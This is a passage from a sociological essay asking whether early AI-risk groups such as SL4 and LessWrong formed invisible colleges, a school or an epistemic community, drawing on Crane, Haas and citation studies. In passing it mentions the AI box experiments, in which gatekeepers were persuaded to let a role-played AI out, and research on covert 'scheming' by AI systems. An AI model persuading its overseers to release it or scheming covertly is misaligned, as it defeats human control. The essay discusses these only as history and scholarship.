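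A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot also cannot be exploited as long as the arithmetic it relies on proves only true statements.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would score higher. The paper therefore added a second program, PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

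According to MIRI, the paper came out of a three-week workshop in April 2013 that improved on earlier work by LaVictoire. All six authors took part. In the acknowledgments, they name Dai, Drescher, Nesov, Slepnev and Armstrong among the people who read drafts, and thank readers on LessWrong separately. They therefore distinguished the colleagues who had read drafts from the wider forum.

Later work continued this line of research. A version appeared at a 2014 workshop of AAAI, a leading AI conference. In 2019, Andrew Critch, who had attended the April workshop, published a generalisation of Löb's theorem for programs with limited computing resources in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both papers and thanks Stiennon for comments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), on programs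 that choose their strategies by reading one another's code, rederives the FairBot result in an appendix. Together these papers form a small research area in Crane's sense, with links to outside work on game theory.

Armstrong's contribution is less closely connected to the published record. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) dealt with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes. Armstrong argued that her decisions depend on how much she cares about her other awakenings.

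Suppose that each time she wakes she can pay x for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total over all awakenings, always buying has an expected value of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy whenever the price is below two-thirds. If she cares about the average per awakening, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should buy only when the price is below one half. These two price limits match the two rival probabilities of tails, but she can work out both without deciding which probability is right.

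In the 2017 version of the paper, Armstrong described his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, meaning that it applies the same approach to puzzles about one's own existence and location. He cited a LessWrong wiki page for updateless decision theory, which shows that an idea from the forum had reached formal research. The citation also shows that there was no standard paper to cite eight years after Dai proposed the idea and six years after Armstrong first wrote about it.

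The circle meets most of Crane's conditions. It had a narrow problem, frequent personal contact, a few people who stayed and wrote together, and ideas from neighbouring fields. But its subject was decision theory, which members studied partly because of AI risk, and it made up a tiny fraction of the three groups. We can therefore infer little from its success about the thousands of other discussions on the lists.

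### Too little to read, too many people talking

The argument against the label starts from Price's view that invisible colleges helped scientists cope with too many papers. People who worried about AI risk had too few. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject.

He was not entirely right. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines in 1959 and 1965, and Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise could have drawn on more than thirty earlier works in AI, philosophy and psychology. The literature was thin and scattered, and people on the lists seem to have done a poor job of finding it. This weakens the case for calling the groups invisible colleges more than the absence of overload does. A new research area naturally has little literature, and Crane's definition does not require an excess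 of it. But Crane thought that contact with the core improved a scientist's knowledge of existing research, and here a central figure had spent about ten years on the lists without learning of much of it.

The lists did create their own overload, and Yudkowsky started his own list partly to escape it. The decision theory list was smaller still, and its members retreated to it from LessWrong for much the same reason that Price's scientists retreated from the journals.

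Size and selectivity are a second difficulty. Price's groups were small, and outsiders could not simply join. The lists and LessWrong were mostly open to anyone with an email address and an interest. Openness alone does not rule them out under Crane's account, since her research area included many transients. But even the transients had published on the problem, whereas someone could read LessWrong for years without contributing or exchanging a word with anyone, so its whole readership should not be counted as a college.

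The third difficulty, and the most serious for Crane's account, is that discussion on the lists often didn't lead to papers. Among Price's scientists, informal talk led to papers, which brought recognition and jobs. The Singularity Institute published little at first. Yudkowsky worked on technical problems with Herreshoff and two others between 2005 and 2007, but they published almost none of the results, partly because they did not want to speed up the development of AI. Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, reported that the philosopher David Chalmers thought the institute's decision theory was a major advance but was frustrated that academic philosophers heard so little about it.

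By about 2010 the institute was trying to change this. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising appeal from 2011, counts seven research papers since the start of 2010, including Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory". GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute's staff that February and recorded that they saw conference papers as a way to improve the institute's prestige. It also recorded that visiting fellows were working to formalise updateless decision theory. The institute had evidently come to see its lack of a formal record as a handicap.

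Still, not everyone wanted academic credit. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a paper for mainstream philosophers on functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory. They offered Dai co-authorship, which an ambitious academic would rarely turn down, but he declined. People in the circle could earn one another's respect without publishing, and some found work at the institute that way. Because these rewards came from inside the network, they are weaker evidence of a contribution to research than recognition from strangers would be.

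### What mailing lists do for academics

Early enthusiasts expected the internet to open up the invisible colleges of established science. The sociologist Uwe Matzat's *Science Communication and Internet Discussion Groups* (1998) set out two rival predictions. One was that mailing lists and newsgroups would give ordinary researchers access to networks previously limited to a small minority of famous researchers. The other, a "peripherality effect", was that the groups would mainly help scientists on the margins, who had the most to gain from extra information and contacts. Matzat tested such claims on Dutch and English scientists in eight disciplines.

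In later work he found no convincing evidence that the groups had produced many new collaborations. If university researchers with similar training and interests seldom became collaborators through a mailing list, it would be unwise to assume that strangers on the Extropians list did.

Matzat's finding counts against mailing lists in general more than against the three groups. The scientists he studied could already find collaborators through their departments, conferences and former supervisors, so a list added little. People interested in AI risk in 2000 had almost none of these, so a list could matter much more to them. The finding is also compatible with the decision theory circle. A forum with thousands of users might produce a dozen lasting partnerships, which would matter a great deal to a tiny research area but still not be a substantial number. The finding does rule out treating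 a subscription as a tie, so anyone who claims that a list was an invisible college has to point to particular people who worked together.

Matzat's later research helps explain when lists do work. *The embeddedness of academic online groups in offline social networks* (2009) examined 49 academic discussion groups and found that researchers participated more actively in those tied to offline academic networks. This fits the idea that people answer questions in public to build a reputation among colleagues they may deal with elsewhere. The AI risk groups mostly lacked ties to academic networks, but they built offline networks of their own. The cooperation paper, for example, came from people who had spent time together in Berkeley. The forum introduced people and gave them problems to discuss, but the joint work depended on meetings and on an institute that could pay for them.

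### Small colleges inside open forums

As a compromise, these arguments suggest that small invisible colleges formed inside the forums, but that the forums as a whole were not invisible colleges. Slepnev came close to describing this in May 2011, when he posted Drescher's puzzle and asked LessWrong's readers whether the site could help to solve such problems, or whether the people on the private list should keep working as a "small clique".

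The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives a similar account from the organisers' side. It describes twelve years of mainly "movement-building", through LessWrong, the Singularity Summits and other programmes, which had produced a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers. The institute would now turn to research. On this view, the invisible college was the group at the workshops that began in November 2012, and LessWrong was a place to recruit its members.

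Drescher had published his book, and Dai had sketched his theory, before LessWrong existed. On the site they found others who were already thinking along the same lines. Its recruits in the usual sense were later arrivals, some of whom became the institute's research associates.

It is also unclear how long the circle remained a college. A LessWrong user replying to Slepnev in 2011 said the list could go weeks or a month without an email, and by the time MIRI's workshops were under way, it was dormant. MIRI opened a public forum for the same kind of research in November 2014, and the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as intended, followed in 2018. So the informal network lasted a few years before an organisation took over much of its work. Crane's life cycle allows for something like this, since successful areas attract students and resources, but from 2012 it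 is hard to distinguish the college from the people MIRI invited to its workshops.

Other candidates for the compromise are weaker. Hanson's 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay brought a select group together only once, and its final stage took place on the open list. Researchers at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute spent thousands of hours discussing strategy for AI risk, but by the early 2010s they had published almost none of it. Those conversations satisfy Lievrouw's definition but not Zuccala's or Crane's. The compromise therefore has one well-documented case, from LessWrong's first five years, and none as good from the Extropians or SL4.

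David's model suggests a drawback of doing research in such a small circle. He distinguished between how freely members of a network talk to one another and how open the network is to different kinds of newcomers, and argued that the two affect its performance differently in the short and the long run. Members of the private list could talk freely, but the list was much less open to different kinds of newcomers. In David's model, scientists adjust their beliefs to those of the colleagues around them. In the simplest case, ten people are all in contact, and each occasionally adopts the view of another chosen at random. They will eventually all agree, and if seven of them start out believing a claim, there is a 70 per cent chance that they will all end up believing it, whether or not it is true. David therefore held that agreement in a network does not establish that a claim is valid.

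Some of the decision theory work avoids this problem because anyone can check it. Barasz and colleagues published their proofs, and two of them wrote a program that verified the results. But no proof settles whether updateless decision theory is the right account of rational choice, and for several years most of the people able to judge the theory were those who had developed it.

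## The case that they formed a school in Crane's sense

Crane called a group a school if it was closed to outside influence and uncritical of its leader's ideas. A group whose members agree because they listen mainly to one another may fit that description. In a footnote that Harvey reprints, she explained her comparison of schools with religious sects, which leave a church to stress doctrines they think it has neglected, build their own organisations and quickly expel members who deviate.

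A school differs from an invisible college partly in degree. Crane thought that a research area needed "some degree of closure" for knowledge to accumulate, and enough outside ideas to keep it from becoming "completely subjective and dogmatic". So evidence that the AI risk groups were inward-looking is not enough to show that they were a school.

### The Skinnerians

Crane's example was the followers of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. She relied on research by David Krantz and wrote only that the group had "some of the characteristics" of a school.

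The Skinnerians isolated themselves partly because others had excluded them, according to Cruz's (2016) *A Fundação do JEAB e o Isolamento Histórico da Análise do Comportamento*. They studied single animals in detail, while most experimental psychologists wanted large groups and statistical tests. In 1951 a leading journal told authors to avoid data from individual subjects wherever possible. After years of rejections, a group of Skinnerians met in a hotel room in April 1957 and agreed to found the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*.

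The founders then argued over what the journal should print. Some wanted to admit other methods and theories, but those who wanted only single-subject experiments on the field's own topics won. The journal later rejected a paper on psychotic behaviour by Ogden Lindsley, a founder on the losing side. Another journal accepted it unchanged, and it won a psychiatric prize in 1962.

Krantz measured the result by counting citations from 1958 to 1969. Of the journals he examined, the Skinnerians' was the least cited by other psychology journals, and they cited it less over time. It also had the highest rate of self-citation, and that rate was rising. Krantz also interviewed psychologists inside and outside the group. Outsiders thought the Skinnerians talked only among themselves, but some outsiders used Skinnerian methods without accepting what they called the Skinnerian religion. The group's techniques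 therefore spread further than citations of its journal suggest.

Skinner later conceded much of the charge. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he wrote that his followers read each other's work and little by other psychologists, who in turn read little of theirs. "The insularity has been costly," he added. Yet Lindsley remembered Skinner as one of those who had wanted the more open journal. A group can evidently become insular around a leader's ideas even when the leader wants it to be more open, so Yudkowsky's own attitude cannot settle whether LessWrong was a school.

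### One founder's essays

The strongest evidence that LessWrong was a school is its canon, the essays by Yudkowsky known as the Sequences. Han, in *Rat Traps*, calls them the "foundational texts" of the rationalists, as people around LessWrong call themselves. Rationalist bloggers also shared terms such as "updating" for changing one's mind and "epistemic status" for a note on how sure the writer is. They cited one another's blogs and the Sequences in what Han calls an "ouroboric citation circle", after the snake that eats its own tail. Han read rationalist blogs from 2015 but never joined the community, and came to find the writing stale.

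LessWrong also supplied the Singularity Institute with supporters and researchers. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 LessWrong post, one person familiar with the institute's visiting fellowship programme recalled an internal points system that rewarded "getting karma on LW or writing conference papers". If this is accurate, the institute treated the approval of LessWrong's readers, who award karma by voting, as an achievement comparable to writing a conference paper.

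The post was a long critique by Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He said that when people rejected their arguments, they often seemed to blame those people's inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments. He also thought the institute looked too much for people who shared its preconceptions, both in hiring and in deciding whose feedback to take seriously. He had read most of the Sequences and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he didn't think they proved that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play.

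This is close to Crane's idea of a school, because a group that attributes disagreement to its critics' defects has no reason to learn from those critics. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, wrote in the comments that when he called its official advisers, most were pleased to hear from him and said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

More recent critics see similar habits in the much larger field of AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who train, find funding and publish within their own community, and who often live with and date one another. Some publish mainly on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they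 wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy and none of them wanted to write any.

Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to one branch of safety research reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences and journals. This resembles Yudkowsky's mistaken belief in 2006 that there were no major works on AI risk to cite. The article also quotes a paper warning that research on "scheming", or covert misbehaviour by AI systems, comes mostly from a small, tight-knit group of authors. The paper compares this research with studies of language in apes fifty years ago, when researchers saw what they hoped to see.

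As with the Skinnerians, though, outsiders were partly responsible for the isolation. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". But the Skinnerians founded a journal after editors had rejected their papers, while the Singularity Institute had submitted few papers to reject. Researchers also had practical reasons to bypass academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which is too slow for work on the newest models. This reason could hardly have applied to SL4 in 2000, when no such models existed.

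Most of this is evidence of insularity, which is only half of Crane's definition. The other half is that followers accept a leader's system without criticism. Karnofsky comes nearest to showing this, but he was describing an institute and its keenest supporters rather than LessWrong as a whole.

### What happened in the offshoots

The comparison with sects has become harder to dismiss because some groups that grew out of the rationalist community did come to resemble them. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in *Asterisk* in August 2025, investigates how this happened. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups, as well as others who knew the community's early days. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Because of these ties, people talked who might have refused an outsider,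 but it is also harder to know how representative the accounts are.

Brennan found the wider community "remarkably functional", with perhaps half a dozen small groups that held very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have done no harm, but others did a great deal, especially the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan connects with six violent deaths.

Several interviewees thought the Sequences contained ideas that a cult could build on. Brennan reads the essays as implying that their author has discovered an art of better thinking, and that people who master it can solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. So some readers arrived hoping for an authority who would remake them and give them a part in saving the world. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not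 to the typical authorities."

Yudkowsky mostly declined the role. Brennan describes him as uninvolved in community-building from the first rationalist group house onwards, and says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. The offshoots had other sources of authority. At Black Lotus, a camp for the Burning Man festival, the leader would discuss a member's objection with several followers, then send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. No single leader was to blame at Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its staff lived together, and its research groups kept their work secret even from one another, so the healthier groups could not correct the others.

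Black Lotus fits Crane's account of how a school treats dissent, and Leverage fits her account of a closed group with its own theory, though it lacked the dominant leader. But their failings cannot simply be attributed to LessWrong, because they arose partly from isolation from the wider community. That community sometimes added to the isolation, as when Leverage researchers went to fewer rationalist parties because they had to defend their organisation there. Brennan also had no comparison group, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. The interviews are good evidence of how a closed group can form around ideas from the Sequences, but not of how often this happened.

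### How LessWrong received its critics

Leading members disagreed in public from the start, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had in their 2008 debate. Karnofsky drew on another internal disagreement when he illustrated his first objection with a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, one of the site's most respected contributors. Dai feared that a proof of an AI's safety would turn out to be wrong, as proofs of security often do in cryptography. He was doubting the central project of the institute on a site that its founder had started.

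Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's theory. First, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute designed an AI to pursue goals it believed to be good and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. Second, he argued that the institute had ignored a safer design. An advanced AI could work as a "tool" that recommends actions without carrying them out, much as Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Third, he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant to the AI that people built.

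LessWrong's readers received Karnofsky's objections warmly. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Holden Karnofsky*, his post "became the most-upvoted article ever on Less Wrong". The older LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name has the same sentence, so the claim probably has a single origin, and later posts may have overtaken his. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser each wrote a full reply, and another user opened separate discussions of the objections. One commenter called Karnofsky the type of person the institute "desperately needs to hire".

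The institute's concessions are more informative than the post's high score, which does not show that readers agreed, since people also vote for posts they want others to see. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the institute. He did not concede the theory, arguing that calling an AI a tool does little to make the underlying mathematics safer. The institute's leaders conceded points about management more readily than points about ideas, which are what matter in Crane's definition. But people can answer an objection and remain unpersuaded without accepting a system uncritically.

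Karnofsky's later career is also evidence against the view that this was a sect that expelled dissenters. He became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, and left in 2024. Now called Coefficient Giving, the organization has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. It is the field's leading funder and also the main funder of Transformer, so it pays for some of the criticism of the field's insularity.

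Still, Karnofsky was a visitor whose opinion could affect donations, so the institute had good reason to treat him well. An ordinary member with an unpopular view had no such protection. The response to Karnofsky's critique shows that LessWrong could welcome a well-argued attack from outside, but not how it treated dissenters who depended on the group for work or friends.

### Differences between the three groups

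The Extropians fit the description of a school least well. Max More was their central figure and had his own journal, but prominent members such as Hanson had intellectual projects that did not derive from More's.

In 1999 Yudkowsky decided to start a separate list for a cause he thought the Extropians neglected. This looks more like Crane's account of how a sect begins, but it was hardly a schism, since people could belong to both lists.

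SL4 came closer to a school than the Extropians did. Yudkowsky ran it, and his *Creating Friendly AI* gave its members a theory to discuss. But SL4 had nothing as extensive as the Sequences, and some of its participants, including Dai, brought ideas they had developed elsewhere.

LessWrong had the fullest canon but also the largest and most varied membership. Within a few years some of its leading writers had started their own blogs. In 2024, Han complained that rationalists craved the approval of a father figure, by then Scott Alexander rather than Yudkowsky. Han thought the community was becoming more of a fandom than a cult, and credited its members with loving self-criticism. The case for calling LessWrong a school is therefore strongest for its first few years, when Yudkowsky's essays made up much of the site and the institute was recruiting from it.

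### Counting outside influences

One could test the claim with Krantz's method by sampling posts from each group and recording where their references and acknowledged influences come from. In a school, few should come from outside the group, and many of the rest should come from the leader. The leader's share is a necessary part of the test because a group of equals who read each other could also cite mostly its own members. The rural sociologists Crane studied directed about half of their choices to people who had published in their area, so a group could do the same and still be an invisible college.

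Nobody seems to have made such a count for the three groups. Their archives would make one possible but not straightforward, because emails often mention ideas without citing a source and a new subject has little outside literature to cite. In 1992 Coleman and Mehlman repeated part of Krantz's study and found that the Skinnerians' self-citation had fallen but remained high compared with other journals. They argued that this might reflect agreement and self-sufficiency, since specialties in other experimental sciences also cite themselves heavily. Cruz replies that specialists in physics or chemistry share most of their theory with the rest of their science, so citing each other does not isolate them. Psychologists shared much less with the rest of their field. By that reasoning, a high rate of self-citation on LessWrong would be a stronger sign of isolation than the same rate in a branch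 of chemistry.

References also don't show whether a group that borrows ideas accepts criticism. On LessWrong, the Sequences drew on psychology, probability theory and physics, and the decision theory circle built on Löb's theorem and earlier work in game theory. LessWrong therefore largely meets Crane's condition that ideas should come in from other areas. But a group can borrow many ideas and still ignore specialists who say it has misunderstood them. A fair test would also compare members who rejected a central idea with similar members who accepted it, to see whether the dissenters stayed, got replies and continued to find collaborators.

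The nearest large measurement concerns the later field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased systems. They used keywords to classify papers as safety, ethics or mixed, then classified authors by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The two camps were of similar size, so the figure would have been about half if authors had paired up regardless of camp.

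The figure overstates how divided the field was. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' ties were with other ethics authors. For each tie between the camps, these percentages imply 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.8 ties within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.1 within ethics. On this calculation, 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83.1 per cent, are within a camp, and the rest are between the two camps, with none to anyone else. The calculation must therefore leave out authors with mixed records, who made up 51 per cent of the network.

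Even so, the specialists are split into two camps, and a few people and papers connect them. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties within a camp rose to 90.7 per cent. Crane's productive scientists linked separate groups in much the same way.

None of this shows that AI safety is a school. Ethics authors were nearly as likely to stay within their own camp, and co-authorship does not indicate whether either camp defers to a leader. The study also covers only papers on safety or ethics, so it cannot measure how much safety researchers work with the rest of computer science.

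It has even less bearing on the early groups. The sample begins eleven years after LessWrong opened and excludes preprints and forum posts, the kind of writing the three groups mostly produced. Many of the researchers it covers may never have used LessWrong. The later division could have come from the early groups' habits, but it could equally have come from the companies, funders and conferences that shaped the field after them.

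## Other labels: subculture, epistemic community, circle, movement

Many people in the three groups fit neither of Crane's categories, the invisible college and the school. Someone who read LessWrong for years and picked up its vocabulary but never wrote a paper did not belong to a college of researchers, and was not necessarily a disciple in a school. Sociologists and political scientists have other terms for groups that form around ideas, and some of these terms do not depend on publication. Some are also compatible with Crane's term, since a subculture can contain an invisible college and a movement can use one.

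### A subculture with its own rules of evidence

Brennan calls the rationalists a subculture in passing. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, use the same word for the community around LessWrong and describe its habits of thought at some length. But nobody seems to have defined the narrower term "epistemic subculture" for any of the three groups. The label is loose, and any definition has to combine the meanings of "epistemic" and "subculture".

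The first half comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, whose book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compared high-energy physics with molecular biology. Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson's *Introduction* (2010) to a journal section on knowledge communities quotes her definition of an epistemic culture as the arrangements and mechanisms that, in a given field, "make up how we know what we know". High-energy physicists work so collectively that it makes little sense to ask which of them knows a result, while molecular biology centres on individual scientists, who deal with one another by exchange.

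An epistemic subculture would then be a group outside the established professions that has its own way of deciding what it knows, along with the vocabulary and identity of any subculture. The AI box experiments, in which three gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out of the box, show what this could mean in practice. The list members were asking whether a determined person could always keep the box shut, and even one such result shows that the answer is no. A psychologist would have wanted many more subjects before concluding anything about how often people give in.

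Shared vocabulary is easy to find in these groups. SL4 took its name from Yudkowsky's scale of future shock, so newcomers had to learn jargon to know what the list was about. For LessWrong, Campos and Schiff mention openness to inconvenient truths, high standards for discussion, and a preference for explicit calculation, even on ethical questions. LessWrong's own reference entry *rationalist movement* names two of the texts that shaped how members argue, *How To Actually Change Your Mind* and *37 Ways Words Can Be Wrong*. It also reproduces a crowdsourced list of members' traits, which includes seeing the prisoner's dilemma everywhere and constantly watching for one's own biases. Members wrote these descriptions themselves, so they are better evidence of what the community admired than of how members behaved.

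The label accounts for some things that "invisible college" does not. It covers the silent readers, who could absorb the group's standards without ties to anyone in it. It also helps explain how a treatise Yudkowsky put online in 2001 could become a standard reference without peer review, because its readers had their own ways of judging it.

But we learn very little about who influenced whom by calling a group a subculture. Suppose two LessWrong users both talk about "updating" on new evidence. One may have learned the word from the other, both may have got it from the Sequences, or one may have brought it from a statistics course. Crane's questionnaires were designed to tell these cases apart, which an observer can't do knowing only that the two users belong to the same subculture.

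The three groups may also have been more than one subculture. Yudkowsky listed anarcho-capitalist ethics among the Extropians' favourite subjects, while LessWrong's entry mentions surveys in which rationalists identify as liberal. Campos and Schiff treat the rationalists as a new subculture that grew out of transhumanism in the late 2000s and early 2010s. People also didn't need special standards to accept some of the groups' work, such as the FairBot proof.

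### Experts whom governments consult

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain how governments cooperate on problems they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that uncertainty leads decision makers to seek advice, which networks of specialists provide. These specialists explain causes and effects, and this affects how a government sees its own interests. Their influence can last if they gain power inside ministries and international secretariats.

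Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with "recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and tests for deciding which claims are valid. They also share a "common policy enterprise", a set of practices for dealing with those problems, presumably because they believe this will improve human welfare.

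LessWrong's most committed members come close to meeting these four conditions. They thought humanity's survival was at stake, expected a self-improving AI to be dangerous unless someone designed it with great care, and had rules for weighing arguments. The policy enterprise is more doubtful, because the Singularity Institute hoped to solve the problem through its own research rather than by advising governments. Haas's wording may be broad enough to include that. The Extropians shared much less, since AI was only one of their subjects and they disagreed about it.

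The obstacle to calling these groups epistemic communities is the requirement of recognised expertise, which Haas's definition puts before the four shared features. Members need not be natural scientists or all use the same methods, but they must be professionals whom others accept as experts. Crane's concept raises the same credential problem, but Haas's definition is stricter in one respect. An unknown author could enter one of Crane's research areas by publishing a paper in it, but to belong to an epistemic community the author would also need others to recognise their expertise.

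Haas's special issue shows how strict the standard was. It covers five epistemic communities, including the specialists who worked on the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control. It describes banking regulators and the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War as only "epistemic-like". Since even these groups fell short, a mailing list with a few academics on it would be very unlikely to qualify.

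Later writers have wanted a broader concept. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research had focused too narrowly on scientists. But Cross still described epistemic communities as professional networks with authoritative expertise, so this broader concept would fit, say, diplomats more easily than hobbyists.

Haas's concept does address how a group's ideas reach people in power, which Crane's leaves out. There is little evidence of this for the early groups, and no sign that any government asked SL4's subscribers for advice. Haas accepted that even genuine experts have limited influence. In the study of the post-war economists, the specialists' agreement mattered only in areas away from the main political struggle.

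### Online groups without credentials

Sociologists often use "epistemic community" more loosely. For Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson, it is any community that works to produce and spread knowledge, and the articles they introduce include studies of amateur naturalists and internet discussion lists. They criticise Haas's version for making such communities seem to appear almost naturally whenever a government has a problem. They would rather study the work of assembling one, such as holding conferences, running journals and giving newcomers an identity. This approach suits the three groups better, because they assembled themselves long before any government took an interest.

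The closest precedent is Akrich's (2010) *From Communities of Practice to Epistemic Communities*, a study of online self-help discussion groups on health from which new activist groups emerged. Participants pooled their experience of health problems and combined it with what they taught themselves from the medical literature. Their opposition to professional experts then led some of them to formalize this knowledge and use it politically. Akrich treats the discussion, not the single message, as the smallest unit of what such a group produces. The same could apply to SL4, where ideas often took shape over long exchanges.

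So people without credentials can form an epistemic community in this looser sense. But the comparison with patients is limited, because a patient knows what it is like to live with an illness and a doctor may not. That knowledge gives the patient a claim to be heard that does not depend on a degree. Nobody on SL4 had any experience of a superintelligent machine, so its members had no special access to the facts. They could offer arguments and a willingness to discuss a question that most professionals ignored.

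Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson also discuss the "community of promise", which may fit SL4 better. People in such a community organise around a future they expect, and this expectation brings them allies, roles and obligations. The early Singularitarians did much of this with very little money. But the same description would fit investors in a new battery technology, so it does not help to decide whether the groups were doing research.

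### The Ahmed study of AI safety

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, applies these ideas most fully to the groups' successors. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Ahmed explained its origins in a podcast discussion recorded in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tightly clustered community at AI events that did not seem to be in the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began to give this community large sums, and Ahmed wanted to see what the money would do. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that year, but the community continued to grow.

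The study describes practices and does not count ties. Its authors first traced the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They then analysed four sites where, in their view, the community both recruits people and produces knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, where Ahmed presented the work in progress, lists them in its summary of the talk:

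1. online community-building, through web forums and career advice
2. forecasts of AI progress
3. research on AI safety
4. prize competitions

The paper's main claim is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its example is an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk), follows the forums, and takes a job at an AI company while reading the community's papers in the evenings. The student never has to leave the community to find colleagues, a career or something to read. A prize, by contrast, can pay outsiders to work on problems that insiders have chosen. Ahmed also described computer science professors who accepted money from Bankman-Fried's fund to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

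The paper calls the result both an epistemic culture and an epistemic community. It defines a "community" as a group with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Unlike Haas's definition, this one does not require recognised expertise, so the paper does not show that AI safety researchers would meet his conditions, let alone that SL4's subscribers would have.

We can learn only a little about the early groups from Ahmed and colleagues' study. They date the community from the early 2000s, but much of what they describe needs money. People on the Extropians list regularly complained that nobody there had the resources to do anything. SL4 had a forum, and some of its members wrote long technical essays, but it had nothing like the later system of career advice and prizes.

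It is also unclear where the community ends, a problem that troubled Crane's critics too. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one coherent whole. Testing this would require checking how often people in each community work with, read or hire people in the others. Ahmed recalled meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise and said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Whether such people count as members depends on whether the observer defines membership by friendships or beliefs.

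Published responses have mostly extended the argument. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) accepted the description of a culture focused on existential risk, but argued that "safety" is a "boundary object", something that different communities can share loosely without agreeing on a definition. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a safe system is one that has passed effective audits and does not discriminate. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, safety mainly means preventing mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could therefore meet one standard but not the other. If Wang is right, a study of one epistemic culture cannot fully explain how the word became so prominent in policy.

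In the podcast, Jacob Metcalf, one of the special issue's editors, praised the paper for showing a deliberate effort to change the course of science. He and his fellow editor Jenna Burrell also said that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community or too quick to generalise, and the editors thought these criticisms showed pressure not to discuss power. They may be right, but because the contributors reviewed one another, a paper about an inward-looking community got some of its reviews from sympathetic colleagues. Nobody from that community took part in the podcast.

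### A circle of acquaintances

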